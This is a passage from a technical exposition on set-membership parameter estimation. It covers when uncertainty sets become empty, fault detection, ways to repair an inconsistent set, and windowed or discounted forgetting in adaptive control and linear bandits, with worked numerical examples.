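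If the drift were 100 times slower, both periods would be only ten times longer. The set would stop containing the true value after about 400 readings and become empty about 400 readings later. The agent would have a wrong set for ten times as long, although the error would be smaller.

The same paper gives an algorithm that avoids the failure by gradually loosening old constraints. The paper's explanation of the failure applies to any set built by intersection, even one that has passed every check for a long time.

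### What emptiness does and does not prove

An empty set shows that something is wrong but not what. The four readings above also fit a constant $\theta$ of 1.25 with noise of up to 0.65. They fit a constant $\theta$ between 1.4 and 1.7 if the sensor malfunctioned on the second reading. The readings could also depend on a variable that the model leaves out. Each explanation requires a different repair, and the readings alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

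Smith and Doyle describe the same ambiguity in robust control models. The engineer can attribute the discrepancies entirely to noise or entirely to errors in the dynamics, and in practice has to run many experiments to separate the two. For example, repeating an input several times shows how much the output varies for that input, provided the system stays constant during the repetitions.

The agent can at least find a small group of readings that conflict. Helly's theorem, a result in geometry, implies that if the constraints on $d$ parameters have no common solution, some group of at most $d+1$ readings has none either, counting the initial set as one reading. With one parameter, two readings are enough, such as 0.6 and 1.9. With the 24 weights of the damping example, the conflict may involve as many as 25 readings, any 24 of which fit together. Each reading in such a group may look normal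 on its own.

A non-empty set proves even less, only that some parameter fits the data so far. That is necessary for the model to be right but not sufficient. Smith and Doyle consider "model validation" a misleading name because a future experiment may still contradict the model. More readings from the same instrument cannot reveal some errors, such as the thermometer's constant offset.

The value of $\gamma_t$ gives a little more warning than a yes-or-no test. In the four-reading example, it reached 0.45 after the third reading, close to the assumed bound of 0.5. However, it also approaches 0.5 when nothing has changed, because the largest and smallest noise values seen so far approach their limits as data accumulate. A value just below the bound is therefore normal after many readings, but a sudden jump late in a run is more suspicious.

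### What delays the alarm

A loose noise bound makes the test less sensitive. The table repeats the earlier example with different assumed bounds, while the actual noise remains uniform and at most 0.5. In each case, the agent sees readings of 1.2 and 0.6 before $\theta$ moves to 1.4.

| Assumed noise bound | Set before the move | Contains 1.4? | Chance that a later reading empties the set | Average wait |
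|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | [0.7, 1.1] | No | 30% | 3.3 readings |
| 0.55 | [0.65, 1.15] | No | 20% | 5 readings |
| 0.6 | [0.6, 1.2] | No | 10% | 10 readings |
| 0.7 | [0.5, 1.3] | No | 0% | No alarm |
| 0.8 | [0.4, 1.4] | Yes | 0% | No alarm |

A bound of 0.7 is the worst choice here because it is tight enough to permanently exclude the true value, 1.4, from the set, yet it never triggers the alarm. A bound of 0.8 doesn't trigger the alarm either, but the set still contains 1.4, so no alarm is needed.

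Adding a safety margin to the noise bound keeps the set valid for longer but also delays the alarm after the set fails. For the drift of 0.001 per reading, raising the assumed bound from 0.5 to 0.55 keeps the true value in the set for about 90 readings instead of 40. The delay between the set's failure and the alarm also grows from about 40 readings to 90.

Uninformative inputs have a similar effect. If the reading is $\theta x$ plus noise, a change in $\theta$ shifts the reading in proportion to $x$. The four-reading example has $x=1$. If the agent used $x=0.1$ after $\theta$ moved to 1.4, each reading would have only a 3% chance of emptying the set, so the average wait would be 33 readings. With $x=0$, the alarm would never go off because the readings wouldn't depend on $\theta$.

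Cautious controllers tend to choose such inputs. Tanaskovic, Fagiano and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive model predictive control with exploring property for constrained linear systems*, warn that minimising the worst-case error over a large initial set leads to very small inputs. These carry little information, so the set shrinks slowly and the controller stays cautious. Their algorithm therefore keeps the output within its limits for every model in the set but optimises performance for only one nominal model. Parsi, Iannelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control with Worst-Case Cost*, minimise the worst case and accept that their controller may learn less as a result.

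Replacing the exact intersection with a simpler outer set can also hide a contradiction. Suppose two parameters $a$ and $b$ are non-negative and an early reading shows that $a+b\le1$. The exact set is a triangle. If the agent stores only the smallest box around it, it keeps the limit of 1 on each parameter but loses the limit on their sum. A later reading that requires $a+b\ge1.5$ contradicts the early one and would empty the triangle, but it leaves a corner of the box. The agent then stores the smallest box around that corner, in which both parameters lie between 0.5 and 1, and does not detect the contradiction.

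Adding a face that limits $a+b$ would have preserved the contradiction. More faces give an earlier alarm but take more computation. Parsi and colleagues use 156 faces for 12 parameters. At each update, they also apply the exact constraints from the last 36 measurements, so simplification can't hide a conflict among those measurements. A conflict with older data can still go unnoticed, because the simplified set is the only record of that data.

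### An emptiness test without a hard noise bound

If the noise can occasionally be very large, no fixed $\bar w$ is valid for all readings. Brändle, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bounded Noise*, limit the average squared noise instead. For a single output with noise scaled to variance 1, their set contains every parameter that satisfies

$$\frac1N\sum_{s=1}^N\big(y_s-\langle x_s,\theta\rangle\big)^2\le\left(1+\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt N}\right)^2,$$

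where $N$ is the number of readings and $\kappa$ depends on the noise distribution and the permitted probability of failure. For Gaussian noise and a 5% failure probability, $\kappa$ is about 3.7.

The least-squares estimate makes the left-hand side as small as possible, so the set is empty exactly when even this estimate fits too poorly. This gives the set a built-in check on the noise level, which an ordinary confidence ellipsoid lacks. If the true standard deviation is 2 instead of 1, the set typically becomes empty after about 15 readings, and if it is 1.1, after about 1,400.

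Brändle and colleagues tested the second case on a simulated oscillator with two state variables. The noise had a standard deviation of 1.1, but the method assumed 1. Their set became empty, which exposed the wrong assumption. A standard ellipsoid built from the same data never became empty, although by then its coverage was about 93% instead of the intended 95%. The controllers designed from the ellipsoid behaved much as they did with the correct noise level, so their behaviour would not have alerted a designer.

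They also prove that, with enough informative data, the set becomes empty if the designer underestimates the noise. If the designer overestimates it, the set may never shrink to a single parameter, as with an overestimated hard bound.

An empty set no longer proves that something is wrong, because unusually large noise can empty the set even if every assumption holds. The 5% limit applies to each sample size separately, so an agent that checks after every reading may have a greater than 5% chance of at least one false alarm over a whole run.

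The set is also much larger than an ordinary confidence interval. After 10,000 readings from a thermometer with noise variance 1, it extends about 0.27 degrees to either side of the average, compared with 0.02 for the usual 95% interval. Its radius is guaranteed to shrink only as $N^{-1/4}$, compared with $N^{-1/2}$ for the error of the estimate.

With drift, the set still excludes the true temperature for a while before it becomes empty. If the room warms by 0.001 degrees per reading, the set loses the current temperature after about 900 readings, because that temperature no longer fits the old readings well enough. But a temperature from the middle of the run fits the readings as a whole better, so the set becomes empty only after about 1,500. A statistical change test, which compares earlier and later readings, may detect such a drift sooner.

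### Detecting faults in machinery

When the noise limits are reliable and a healthy machine has constant parameters, an empty set is good evidence of a fault. Smith and Doyle suggested detecting faults this way and tracking the size of the noise and model error needed to explain the data. A gradual increase would suggest wear, and a sudden jump would suggest a failure.

*Set-Membership Estimation for Fault Diagnosis of Nonlinear Systems* (Tsolakis, Ferranti and Reppa, 2024) tests the method on a simulated ship with three thrusters. Each thruster has one unknown parameter, its effectiveness, which is 1 if the thruster is healthy and 0 if it produces no thrust. At each step, the detector finds the combinations of effectiveness values that could explain the ship's latest movement and keeps only those that also remain from earlier steps.

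Sensor noise makes this harder, because the detector has only noisy measurements of the ship's position and speed at the start of each step. Errors in these measurements pass through the nonlinear equations of motion and change the predicted movement. Tsolakis and colleagues bound this effect and widen the constraints to allow for it. In a test without a fault, the set stayed non-empty and closed in on the healthy values. In a version that didn't account for sensor noise, the set became empty several times, which caused false alarms.

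In a second test, the right thruster dropped to 20% effectiveness after 20 seconds. A detector that stored its set as a box raised the alarm 1 second later. Adding faces between those of the box cut the delay to 0.56 seconds.

To identify which thruster has failed, the detector starts a new set from the data after the alarm. It compares each thruster's new range of possible effectiveness with the range just before the alarm. If the two ranges don't overlap, it reports that thruster as faulty. This works only if the other assumptions hold, since a gust of wind stronger than the assumed limit could also empty the set. In the simulation, the wind, waves and sensor noise stayed within the limits given to the detector, so the results don't show how it would perform with wrong limits. The method also can't detect a fault in an idle thruster, because the thruster doesn't affect the ship's movement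 while idle.

A designer may want to know beforehand whether a given fault is certain to trigger the alarm. *Guaranteed Model-Based Fault Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) studies this for systems that switch between several operating modes. It calls a fault $T$-detectable if $T$ samples are always enough to detect it, and gives an exact condition for checking any given $T$. Proving that no value of $T$ is large enough can be much harder.

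Suppose a healthy machine has a single parameter $\theta$, known to be 1.0, a fault changes it to 1.4, and the noise is again at most 0.5. Healthy readings lie between 0.5 and 1.5, and faulty ones between 0.9 and 1.9. Every faulty reading could fall between 0.9 and 1.5, where it would also fit a healthy machine, so no number of readings $T$ guarantees detection. If the noise is uniform, though, each faulty reading has a 40% chance of exceeding 1.5, and ten readings reveal the fault in more than 99% of cases. If the fault changed $\theta$ to 2.1, every faulty reading would be at least 1.6, so one reading would be enough to detect it.

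## Repairing the set after no parameter fits

When no parameter fits the data, the agent can no longer plan with its uncertainty set, and the readings alone may not reveal what went wrong. A sensible order of work is:

1. Switch to an action or controller that is safe without the learned set.
2. Find the readings that conflict.
3. Decide which assumption to relax: the noise bound, the reliability of every reading, the constancy of the parameter or the model class.
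4. Rebuild the set under the relaxed assumption.
5. Test the rebuilt set on new readings before relying on it.

Making the set non-empty again is easy, because almost any relaxation does it. However, the new set may still exclude the true parameter.

### A fallback that does not need the learned set

In a bandit, the fallback can be an action whose reward is already known, such as the safe action worth 0.5 in the earlier example. For a controller, it can be a fixed feedback rule. Lu and colleagues and Parsi and colleagues both use a rule $u=Kx$, which they design in advance to stabilise the system for every parameter in the initial set. The rule still stabilises the system after the learned set becomes empty, provided that the initial set contains the current true parameter.

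A rule that stabilises the system can still break the state or input limits if the system starts in the wrong state. Suppose $x_{t+1}=ax_t+u_t+w_t$, with $a$ between 0.8 and 1.4 and $|w_t|\le0.5$, and the limits are $|x_t|\le2$ and $|u_t|\le1.5$. The rule $u_t=-x_t$ keeps within both limits from any starting state between −1.5 and 1.5, because the next state is then at most $0.4\cdot1.5+0.5=1.1$ in size. From a state of 1.9, the rule gives an input of −1.9, which exceeds the input limit.

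Parsi and colleagues calculate such a safe region once, for the whole initial set, and require every plan to end in it. In Lu and colleagues' controller, the region grows as the parameter set shrinks, which allows more ambitious plans. But if the shrunken set was wrong, the larger region may not be safe. A designer who wants a reliable fallback should also calculate the region for the initial set and keep the state inside it, or close enough to return to it under any parameter in the initial set.

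The fallback may have to stay in use after the agent rebuilds the set. Lu and colleagues prove that their planner always finds a solution, because the previous plan still works for any smaller set. That plan may not work for an enlarged set, so the controller should keep using the fallback until it finds a plan that is safe for the whole rebuilt set.

Because a cautious fallback produces little information, adding small test inputs within the safe limits speeds up the rebuilding.

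### Finding the readings that conflict

The agent can isolate a conflict by removing the readings one at a time. If the uncertainty set is still empty without a reading, the agent leaves that reading out. Otherwise, it puts the reading back. The remaining readings conflict, but any smaller group of them is consistent. For the readings 1.2, 0.6, 1.5 and 1.9, with noise of at most 0.5, this leaves 0.6 and 1.9. The procedure requires one feasibility test per reading.

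*Set-Membership Localization via Range Measurements* (Calafiore, 2026) solves a single convex program instead. The task is to locate an object from its measured distances to known points. The program can widen each measurement's error bounds by a different amount, and it minimises the total widening. Measurements whose bounds had to be widened are suspect, and the user can either repeat the experiment or continue with the wider bounds.

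For the four readings, the smallest total enlargement is 0.3. All of it can go to the reading of 0.6, which gives $\theta=1.4$, or to the reading of 1.9, which gives $\theta=1.1$, or it can be split between them in any proportion. The program therefore identifies the conflicting pair but not which reading is faulty. If a fifth reading of 1.8 arrives, the best solutions have $\theta$ between 1.3 and 1.4, and most of the enlargement goes to the reading of 0.6.

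Calafiore's program can also require the enlarged set to contain a ball of a chosen radius. With a radius of 0.1, the four readings give an interval of width 0.2 that can lie anywhere between 1.0 and 1.6, depending on which of the equally good solutions the solver returns. The width comes from the designer's choice of radius, so it does not measure how uncertain $\theta$ is.

With more readings, the pattern of conflicts helps identify the cause. If one reading is faulty, it appears in every conflict. If the parameter jumped, each conflict involves readings from both before and after the jump. If the noise bound is too low, even readings taken close together can conflict. If the model class is wrong, conflicts tend to depend on the inputs, as when a heater's readings at high power contradict those at low power.

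### Comparing repairs on the four readings

The table compares several repairs under three possible explanations. In the first, which is true in the example, $\theta$ moved from 1.0 to 1.4 after the second reading. In the second, $\theta$ is still 1.0 and the sensor malfunctioned on the last reading. In the third, $\theta$ has always been 1.3 and the noise can reach 0.7. The initial set is assumed to run from 0 to 3.

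| Repair | New set | Contains 1.4 (parameter moved)? | Contains 1.0 (last reading faulty)? | Contains 1.3 (noise up to 0.7)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the noise bound to 0.65 | 1.25 only | No | No | No |
| Raise the noise bound to 0.8 | [1.1, 1.4] | Yes | No | Yes |
| Drop the reading of 0.6 | [1.4, 1.7] | Yes | No | No |
| Drop the reading of 1.9 | [1.0, 1.1] | No | Yes | No |
| Allow any one reading to be wrong | [1.0, 1.1] and [1.4, 1.7] | Yes | Yes | No |
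| Keep only the last two readings | [1.4, 2.0] | Yes | No | No |
| Widen the previous set by 0.4 on each side, then apply the last reading | [1.4, 1.5] | Yes | No | No |
| Return to the initial set | [0, 3] | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every repair restores consistency, but only returning to the initial set restores coverage under all three explanations. Returning to it discards everything the agent has learned. Relearning is quick with one parameter and uniform noise, where the set shrinks to a width of 0.1 after about 19 new readings on average, but it can take much longer with many parameters.

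Raising the noise bound to the smallest consistent value, 0.65, is the worst choice. It fails even if the original noise bound was too low, because the smallest consistent bound is usually still below the true one. It also disables the alarm. If $\theta$ is 1.4 and the noise is at most 0.5, new readings lie between 0.9 and 1.9. They all fit a value of 1.25 with noise of up to 0.65, so the agent would keep this wrong value indefinitely.

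Keeping only recent readings works here because the cut falls exactly at the change. The agent doesn't know when the change happened, so it might keep the longest run of recent readings that fit together. Suppose the four readings had been 0.6, 0.8, 1.5 and 1.7, and the true value had again moved from 1.0 to 1.4. The last three readings fit together and give the interval [1.2, 1.3], which excludes the new value of 1.4 because the reading of 0.8 predates the change.

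### Allowing a stated number of violations

If a sensor occasionally malfunctions, the agent can allow for faulty readings from the start. Jaulin, Walter and Didrit formalised this idea in 1996. Their relaxed intersection keeps every parameter that fits all but at most $q$ of the readings. If $\mathbb X_i$ is the set of parameters that fit reading $i$, and there are $\ell$ readings, then

$$\theta\in\bigcap^{\{q\}}\mathbb X_i\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \#\{i:\theta\in\mathbb X_i\}\ge\ell-q.$$

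With $q=0$ this is the ordinary intersection. With $q=1$, the readings 1.2, 0.6, 1.5 and 1.9 give the two intervals in the table, and with $q=2$ they give [0.7, 2.0]. If at most $q$ readings violate their bounds, the set contains the true value, even if the agent doesn't know which ones are faulty.

The guarantee depends on $q$, and choosing the smallest $q$ that makes the set non-empty repeats the mistake of using the smallest noise bound. For the readings 0.6, 0.8, 1.5 and 1.7, $q=1$ is enough to make the set non-empty, but the set excludes 1.4 because that value is incompatible with the first two readings.

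Relaxed intersections suit isolated faults better than lasting changes. If the agent has 100 readings from before the move to 1.4 and the noise is uniform, about 40 of them are incompatible with the new value, so a small $q$ excludes it. Counting violations only within a recent window eventually removes the old readings, but until then the window can contain more than $q$ violations.

*Contractor Filters* (Rohou, 2026) uses such windows to track a moving robot. The filter moves its set of possible states forward according to the robot's dynamics, then intersects it with the relaxed intersection of the latest measurements. Each new set depends on the previous one, so the relaxation must be in place before the set loses the true state. The filter stores the constraints rather than a single box or ellipsoid, so it can represent separate regions. A controller that can use only one interval would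 have to replace the two intervals in the table with [1.0, 1.7].

Rohou's simulations included outliers, ambiguous landmarks and maps with repeated features, and the set retained the true state in every configuration tested. A particle filter, which represents the possible states by weighted samples, became less reliable when measurements had a persistent bias or different places looked alike. The bias stayed within the assumed error bounds, so it didn't violate the assumptions behind the set.

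A relaxed intersection can take a long time to compute. Trying every way to drop 10 of 100 readings would take about $1.7\times10^{13}$ intersections. Carbonnel, Trombettoni and colleagues show in *Q-Intersection Algorithms for Constraint-Based Robust Parameter Estimation* that for boxes the problem is equivalent to searching a graph for groups of nodes that are all connected to each other. With one parameter, sorting the interval endpoints is enough.

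A related approach replaces the count with a probability. *Chance constrained sets approximation* (2021) notes that outliers or unbounded noise often empty the feasible parameter set, especially if the assumed noise bound is small. It instead looks for the parameters that would each fit a random new reading with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. If $\theta$ is 1.4, the noise is uniform up to 0.5 and $\epsilon=0.1$, this set is [1.3, 1.5]. The agent needs readings that represent the system's current behaviour to estimate this set, so readings from before a change can still mislead it.

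### Rescuing a bounding ellipsoid

Some estimators replace the feasible parameter set with an ellipsoid that contains it. Unlike a confidence ellipsoid, it relies on a hard noise bound and can become empty. Rao and Huang (1993), in *Tracking characteristics of an OBE parameter-estimation algorithm*, study how such an estimator tracks changing parameters and add a rescue procedure. A preprint appears in a project report by Huang and Liu (1992), *Real-Time Aggressive Image Data Compression*.

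The ellipsoid at time $t$ contains all parameters with

$$(\theta-\theta_t)^\top P_t^{-1}(\theta-\theta_t)\le\sigma_t^2,$$

where $\theta_t$ is its centre and $P_t$ determines its shape. Each reading restricts the parameters to a strip between two parallel planes. The algorithm combines the strip with the old ellipsoid, giving weight $\lambda_t$ to the strip and $1-\lambda_t$ to the ellipsoid, and chooses $\lambda_t$ to make $\sigma_t^2$ as small as possible. A negative $\sigma_t^2$ means that the two don't overlap.

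The rescue procedure then enlarges the previous ellipsoid until it overlaps the strip, enlarges it further by a fixed amount, and repeats the update. Rao and Huang prefer this to raising the noise bound because it moves the ellipsoid's centre towards the new parameter. The second-to-last row of the table shows a simplified version of this procedure. It also shows that the procedure moves the set away from the true parameter if the last reading was faulty.

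The extra amount matters. If the last reading had been 1.8 instead of 1.9, the smallest enlargement that restores an overlap would leave only 1.3, and the agent would have to widen the previous set by a further 0.1 to include 1.4.

This ellipsoid can also recover the truth without a rescue, because each update reduces the weight of the older data. Let $g_t$ be the left-hand side of the inequality above, evaluated at the true parameter, minus $\sigma_t^2$. The ellipsoid contains the truth exactly when $g_t\le0$. If the parameter jumps once and then stays constant, Rao and Huang's equations give

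$$g_t=(1-\lambda_t)\,g_{t-1}+\lambda_t\,(v_t^2-\gamma^2),$$

where $v_t$ is the noise and $\gamma$ its assumed bound. The last term is never positive while the bound holds. Suppose $g$ is 4 after the jump, $\lambda_t$ is 0.2 at each update, $\gamma$ is 1 and $v_t^2$ averages one third. Then $g$ falls below zero after about nine updates. The result requires that the ellipsoid doesn't become empty and that updates continue.

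In the simulations, the output depended on its own previous value, with coefficient −0.5, and on a random input, with coefficient 1. When both coefficients changed by 1% every ten readings, the ellipsoid always contained them. When the input coefficient changed by 100% at reading 500, the true coefficients fell outside the ellipsoid and were usually back inside within 50 readings. During this period the ellipsoids became smaller than before, so their size made the estimates look more accurate than they were.

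In another run, the same jump emptied the ellipsoid and triggered the rescue, and the new ellipsoid contained the true parameters at the next reading. A clear contradiction can therefore lead to faster recovery than a mild one that doesn't trigger the rescue. When Rao and Huang doubled the assumed limit on the squared noise, the ellipsoid was larger and always contained the true parameters.

*Convergence analysis of the quasi-OBE algorithm and related performance issues* (2007) describes a variant that is more likely to keep time-varying parameters inside its ellipsoid. If the parameters leave the ellipsoid, the variant's point estimate remains usable.

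### Rebuilding with an uncertain noise bound

If the agent decides that the noise bound was too low, it should raise the bound above the smallest value consistent with the readings. For a constant $\theta$, that value is half the difference between the largest and smallest readings. If the noise is uniform, it averages $(n-1)/(n+1)$ times the true bound for $n$ readings, so the agent can correct it by dividing by this fraction. With four readings, the correction turns 0.65 into 0.65 · 5/3, about 1.08, and gives a set from 0.82 to 1.68. With 100 readings, the correction is only 2%. Correcting the estimate this way makes it right on average but doesn't guarantee that the new bound is high enough.

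*Simple Inference on Functionals of Set-Identified Parameters Defined by Linear Moments* (2018) draws a similar distinction for econometric parameters limited by conditions on averages of the data. If sampling error makes these conditions incompatible, relaxing them slightly gives a non-empty set. When the required relaxation shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, inference is valid for the true parameter. Otherwise the model is wrong, and inference is valid only for a "pseudo-true" value defined by the relaxed conditions.

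Overstating the noise bound limits how far the set can shrink. With one parameter and constant input 1, if the bound is 0.1 too high, the set always contains every value within 0.1 of $\theta$. The general limit given earlier, $\rho\sqrt{N/c}$ for a bound that is too high by up to $\rho$, applies to the exact feasible set. For sets whose faces have fixed directions, Lu and colleagues prove only the looser limit $\rho N\tau/c$ in each of those directions, where $\tau$ is the largest size of the data matrix $D_t$. With $\rho=0.1$, $N=20$, $c=5$ and $\tau=1$, the two limits are 0.2 and 0.4.

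In *Novel Blind Variants of the OBE Algorithm*, Nayeri, Lin and Deller propose ellipsoid algorithms that estimate the noise bound automatically. This can improve accuracy in a stable system, but after a contradiction the agent first has to establish that the noise bound caused it, rather than a change in the parameter.

### Testing the rebuilt set

The agent should test a repair on readings it didn't use to make the repair. It can start a second set from the initial set, update it with only new readings, and check whether it still overlaps the repaired set. If the repaired set contains only 1.25 and $\theta$ is 1.4, a second set with the original noise bound of 0.5 excludes 1.25 as soon as a reading exceeds 1.75. With uniform noise, this takes about seven readings on average.

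If the second set used the raised bound of 0.65, it would never exclude 1.25. When the original bound is in doubt, the agent can instead check whether the new readings average 1.25. In the example they average 1.4, and a test at the 5% level has an even chance of detecting the difference after about 14 readings. But this test assumes that the noise averages zero, which a hard noise bound doesn't require.

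New readings can also rule out one of the two intervals left by allowing one violation. If $\theta$ has moved to 1.4, each new reading has a 30% chance of exceeding 1.6, which would rule out the lower interval. If $\theta$ is still 1.0, each has a 40% chance of falling below 0.9, which would rule out the upper one. Until one interval is ruled out, a robust agent should choose actions that are safe for both.

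## Choosing how fast to forget old data

If an agent repairs its uncertainty set only after data contradict it, the set may already have excluded the true parameter for a long time. An agent that expects change can instead reduce the influence of old data from the start. Faster forgetting reduces the error from outdated readings but leaves fewer readings to average out the noise, so the designer needs some idea of how fast the parameter changes.

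### Windows and discount factors

A sliding window keeps only the last $W$ readings. For the thermometer in the warming room, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta_t=\frac1W\sum_{s=t-W+1}^{t}y_s.$$

Its lag of about $vW/2$ and its 95% half-width of $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt W$ follow as before, with $W$ in place of $n$. Their sum is smallest at

$$W=\left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{v}\right)^{2/3}.$$

With $\sigma=1$ and $v=0.001$, the best window is about 157 readings, with a lag of 0.08 and a half-width of 0.16. An interval that allows only for noise contains the current temperature about 83% of the time. Extending the interval by the lag on both sides raises coverage to 97.5%. If the designer knows the room is warming, shifting the interval up by 0.08 restores 95% coverage without widening it.

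The table shows what happens when the designer uses a wrong guess of the drift to choose the window and to calculate the lag added to both sides. The true drift is 0.001 throughout.

| Assumed drift | Window | Interval on either side | Actual lag | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 34 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 99.7% |
| 0.001 | 157 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 97.5% |
| 0.0005 | 249 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 84% |
| 0.0001 | 727 | 0.11 | 0.36 | below 0.1% |

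A designer who cares about coverage should overestimate the drift. A guess ten times too large makes the interval about twice as wide as necessary but still valid, whereas a guess ten times too small makes it less than half as wide as it should be, so it almost never contains the true value.

Exponential discounting reduces the weight of every reading by a factor $\gamma<1$ at each step:

$$\hat\theta_t=\frac{\sum_{s\le t}\gamma^{t-s}y_s}{\sum_{s\le t}\gamma^{t-s}}.$$

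After a long run, this estimate is as noisy as a plain average of $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ readings, and the average age of its data is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ readings. With $\gamma=0.9873$, these are about 157 and 78, the same as for the window of 157. Under steady drift, the two methods therefore have the same lag and half-width.

Fifty readings after a sudden jump in temperature, discounting gives 47% of the weight to new data, compared with 32% for the window. After 157 readings, the window no longer contains any readings of the old temperature, while discounting still gives them 13% of the weight. Discounting also needs less memory, because the agent only has to update running sums instead of storing the last $W$ readings.

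### Loosening old constraints

With a feasible parameter set, the agent can keep an old constraint and loosen it by the largest change possible since the reading. Suppose $y_s=\langle x_s,\theta_s\rangle+w_s$, the noise is at most $\bar w$, and the parameter moves by at most $v$ per step. At time $t$, the current parameter must satisfy

$$|y_s-\langle x_s,\theta\rangle|\le\bar w+(t-s)\,v\,\|x_s\|\qquad\text{for every }s\le t.$$

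In the earlier example with readings 1.2, 0.6, 1.5 and 1.9, the parameter moved from 1.0 to 1.4 after the second reading. If the agent allows for a change of 0.4 per step, its set is $[1.0,1.5]$ after the third reading and $[1.4,1.9]$ after the fourth, and both contain 1.4. If it allows for only 0.2, the set after the third reading is $[1.0,1.3]$, which excludes 1.4, but the set after the fourth is $[1.4,1.5]$, which contains it. Loosening the set can therefore readmit a parameter value that the agent had excluded.

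Tanaskovic and colleagues use this idea in the algorithm that avoids their damping failure. Let $\varphi_t$ be the recent inputs that determine the output at time $t$. The designer states the possible parameter changes $\delta$ in one step as linear inequalities, $K\delta\le l$. The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. Start with an initial set that contains the parameter at all times.
2. At each step, record the inputs $\varphi_t$ and the measured output $y_t$.
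3. Solve two linear programs to find $\underline\vartheta_t$ and $\overline\vartheta_t$, the smallest and largest values of $\varphi_t^\top\delta$ for any permitted $\delta$. These are the limits on how much one step of change could alter the output for these inputs.
4. Loosen the constraints from all earlier readings by one more step, leave those of the initial set unchanged, and add two constraints for the new reading.
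5. If the list of constraints exceeds a chosen length, drop the oldest. Return to step 2.

At time $t$, the constraint from time $k$ is

$$-\bar\epsilon+(t-k)\,\underline\vartheta_k\ \le\ \varphi_k^\top\theta-y_k\ \le\ \bar\epsilon+(t-k)\,\overline\vartheta_k,$$

where $\bar\epsilon$ is the combined limit on disturbance and sensor noise. If these limits, the rate limits and the initial set are all correct, the set always contains the current parameter and never becomes empty.

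With many parameters, old constraints can quickly become less useful, because the agent has to allow for the worst combination of changes. Suppose each of the 24 weights in the damping example could change by 0.001 per step and all the recorded inputs had their largest permitted size, 1.5. Each step would then loosen the constraint by 0.036, so the original tolerance of 0.35 would double in about ten steps.

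A controller must also account for how the parameter may change while it carries out its plan. Tanaskovic and colleagues therefore predict a separate set for each future step by loosening the current constraints further, without any new readings. For the last step, they use the whole initial set and require the plan to end in a steady state. The output must stay within its limits for every parameter in each predicted set.

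This solves the problem that enlarging a set can make an earlier plan unsafe. The current set may grow from one step to the next, but the set predicted for any particular future moment can only shrink, because each new reading adds constraints. A plan that was safe when the controller made it therefore stays safe, and the controller can always find a solution if it had one at the start.

This makes the controller more cautious, especially near the end of the plan. In the damping simulation with 30-step plans, the output stayed within its limits for all 1,000 steps. When Tanaskovic and colleagues removed the requirement that the end of the plan be safe for the whole initial set, the controller failed to find a plan at four time steps, and its mean squared tracking error fell by only 3%.

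The guarantee holds only if the parameter drifts no faster than the assumed rate limit. In the earlier one-parameter example, with a drift of 0.001 per reading, the set stopped containing the true value after about 40 readings on average. If the agent keeps all its constraints but loosens them for a drift of only 0.0001, this happens after about 42 readings, and even a limit of 0.0009 delays it only to about 125. Overestimating the limit is again safer, but it makes the set wider. For a parameter that doesn't change, the set extends about 0.04 to either side with a limit of 0.001 and about 0.13 with a limit of 0.01.

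Bujarbaruah, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive MPC under Time Varying Uncertainty*, apply the method to systems whose dynamics are known except for a changing offset:

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+E\theta_t+w_t.$$

The matrices $A$, $B$ and $E$ are known, and $\theta_t$ could be the heat that a room loses through an open window. Subtracting the known part $Ax_t+Bu_t$ from the next state leaves $E\theta_t$ plus noise, so the agent learns the same amount about the offset whatever input it chooses, unlike in the damping example. Because $E$ is constant, the agent has to calculate the effect of one step of drift only once. All old constraints then loosen at the same rate, so storing the tightest constraint in each direction is enough to reproduce the exact set.

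Bujarbaruah and colleagues prove that the set always contains the true offset if the limits on the offset are correct. They also give a version in which the state may violate its limits with a small stated probability. The designer can treat errors in $A$ and $B$ as part of the offset, but then needs valid limits on their size and rate of change.

### Forgetting in linear bandits

A linear bandit agent can build its confidence ellipsoid from recent data only. For a window of $W$ rounds and actions of length at most 1, it uses

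$$V_t=\lambda I+\sum_{s=t-W}^{t-1}X_sX_s^\top,\qquad \|\theta-\hat\theta_t\|_{V_t}\le\sqrt\lambda\,S+R\sqrt{2\log\frac T\delta+d\log\Big(1+\frac{W}{\lambda d}\Big)},$$

where $\hat\theta_t$ is the regularised least-squares estimate from the same rounds. Russac, Vernade and Cappé (2019), in *Weighted Linear Bandits for Non-Stationary Environments*, use discounting instead, which requires two matrices:

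$$V_t=\lambda I+\sum_{s<t}\gamma^{t-1-s}X_sX_s^\top,\qquad \tilde V_t=\lambda I+\sum_{s<t}\gamma^{2(t-1-s)}X_sX_s^\top.$$

The matrix $\tilde V_t$ contains squared weights because giving a reading half the weight divides its contribution to the variance by four. The ellipsoid consists of all $\theta$ with

$$\|\theta-\hat\theta_t\|_{V_t\tilde V_t^{-1}V_t}\le\sqrt\lambda\,S+R\sqrt{2\log\frac1\delta+d\log\Big(1+\frac{1}{\lambda d(1-\gamma^2)}\Big)}.$$

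Such a guarantee can't hold in all rounds of an unlimited run at once, although Russac and colleagues state that it does. The radius stops growing, but an agent that keeps forgetting old data continually replaces its estimation error with a new random one, so the error eventually exceeds any fixed radius. *Time-Uniform Self-Normalized Concentration for Discounted Least Squares* (2026) covers the limits of such guarantees and how to correct them. For a run of known length $T$, replacing $1/\delta$ with $T/\delta$ is enough. In one dimension with $\gamma=0.9873$, $R=S=\lambda=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and a million rounds, this raises the radius from about 4.1 to 7.1.

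With high probability, each ellipsoid contains a weighted average of past parameters, $\bar\theta_t$, but even with the larger radius it may not contain the current parameter, $\theta_t$. Bounding the regret therefore also requires a limit on the distance between $\bar\theta_t$ and $\theta_t$.

### The error in the window analysis

Cheung and colleagues, who introduced the windowed method, claimed that this distance is at most the total change within the window. Touati and Vincent (2020), in *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes*, showed that the proof is wrong and that three later papers repeated the error. They credit Peng Zhao with finding the error first.

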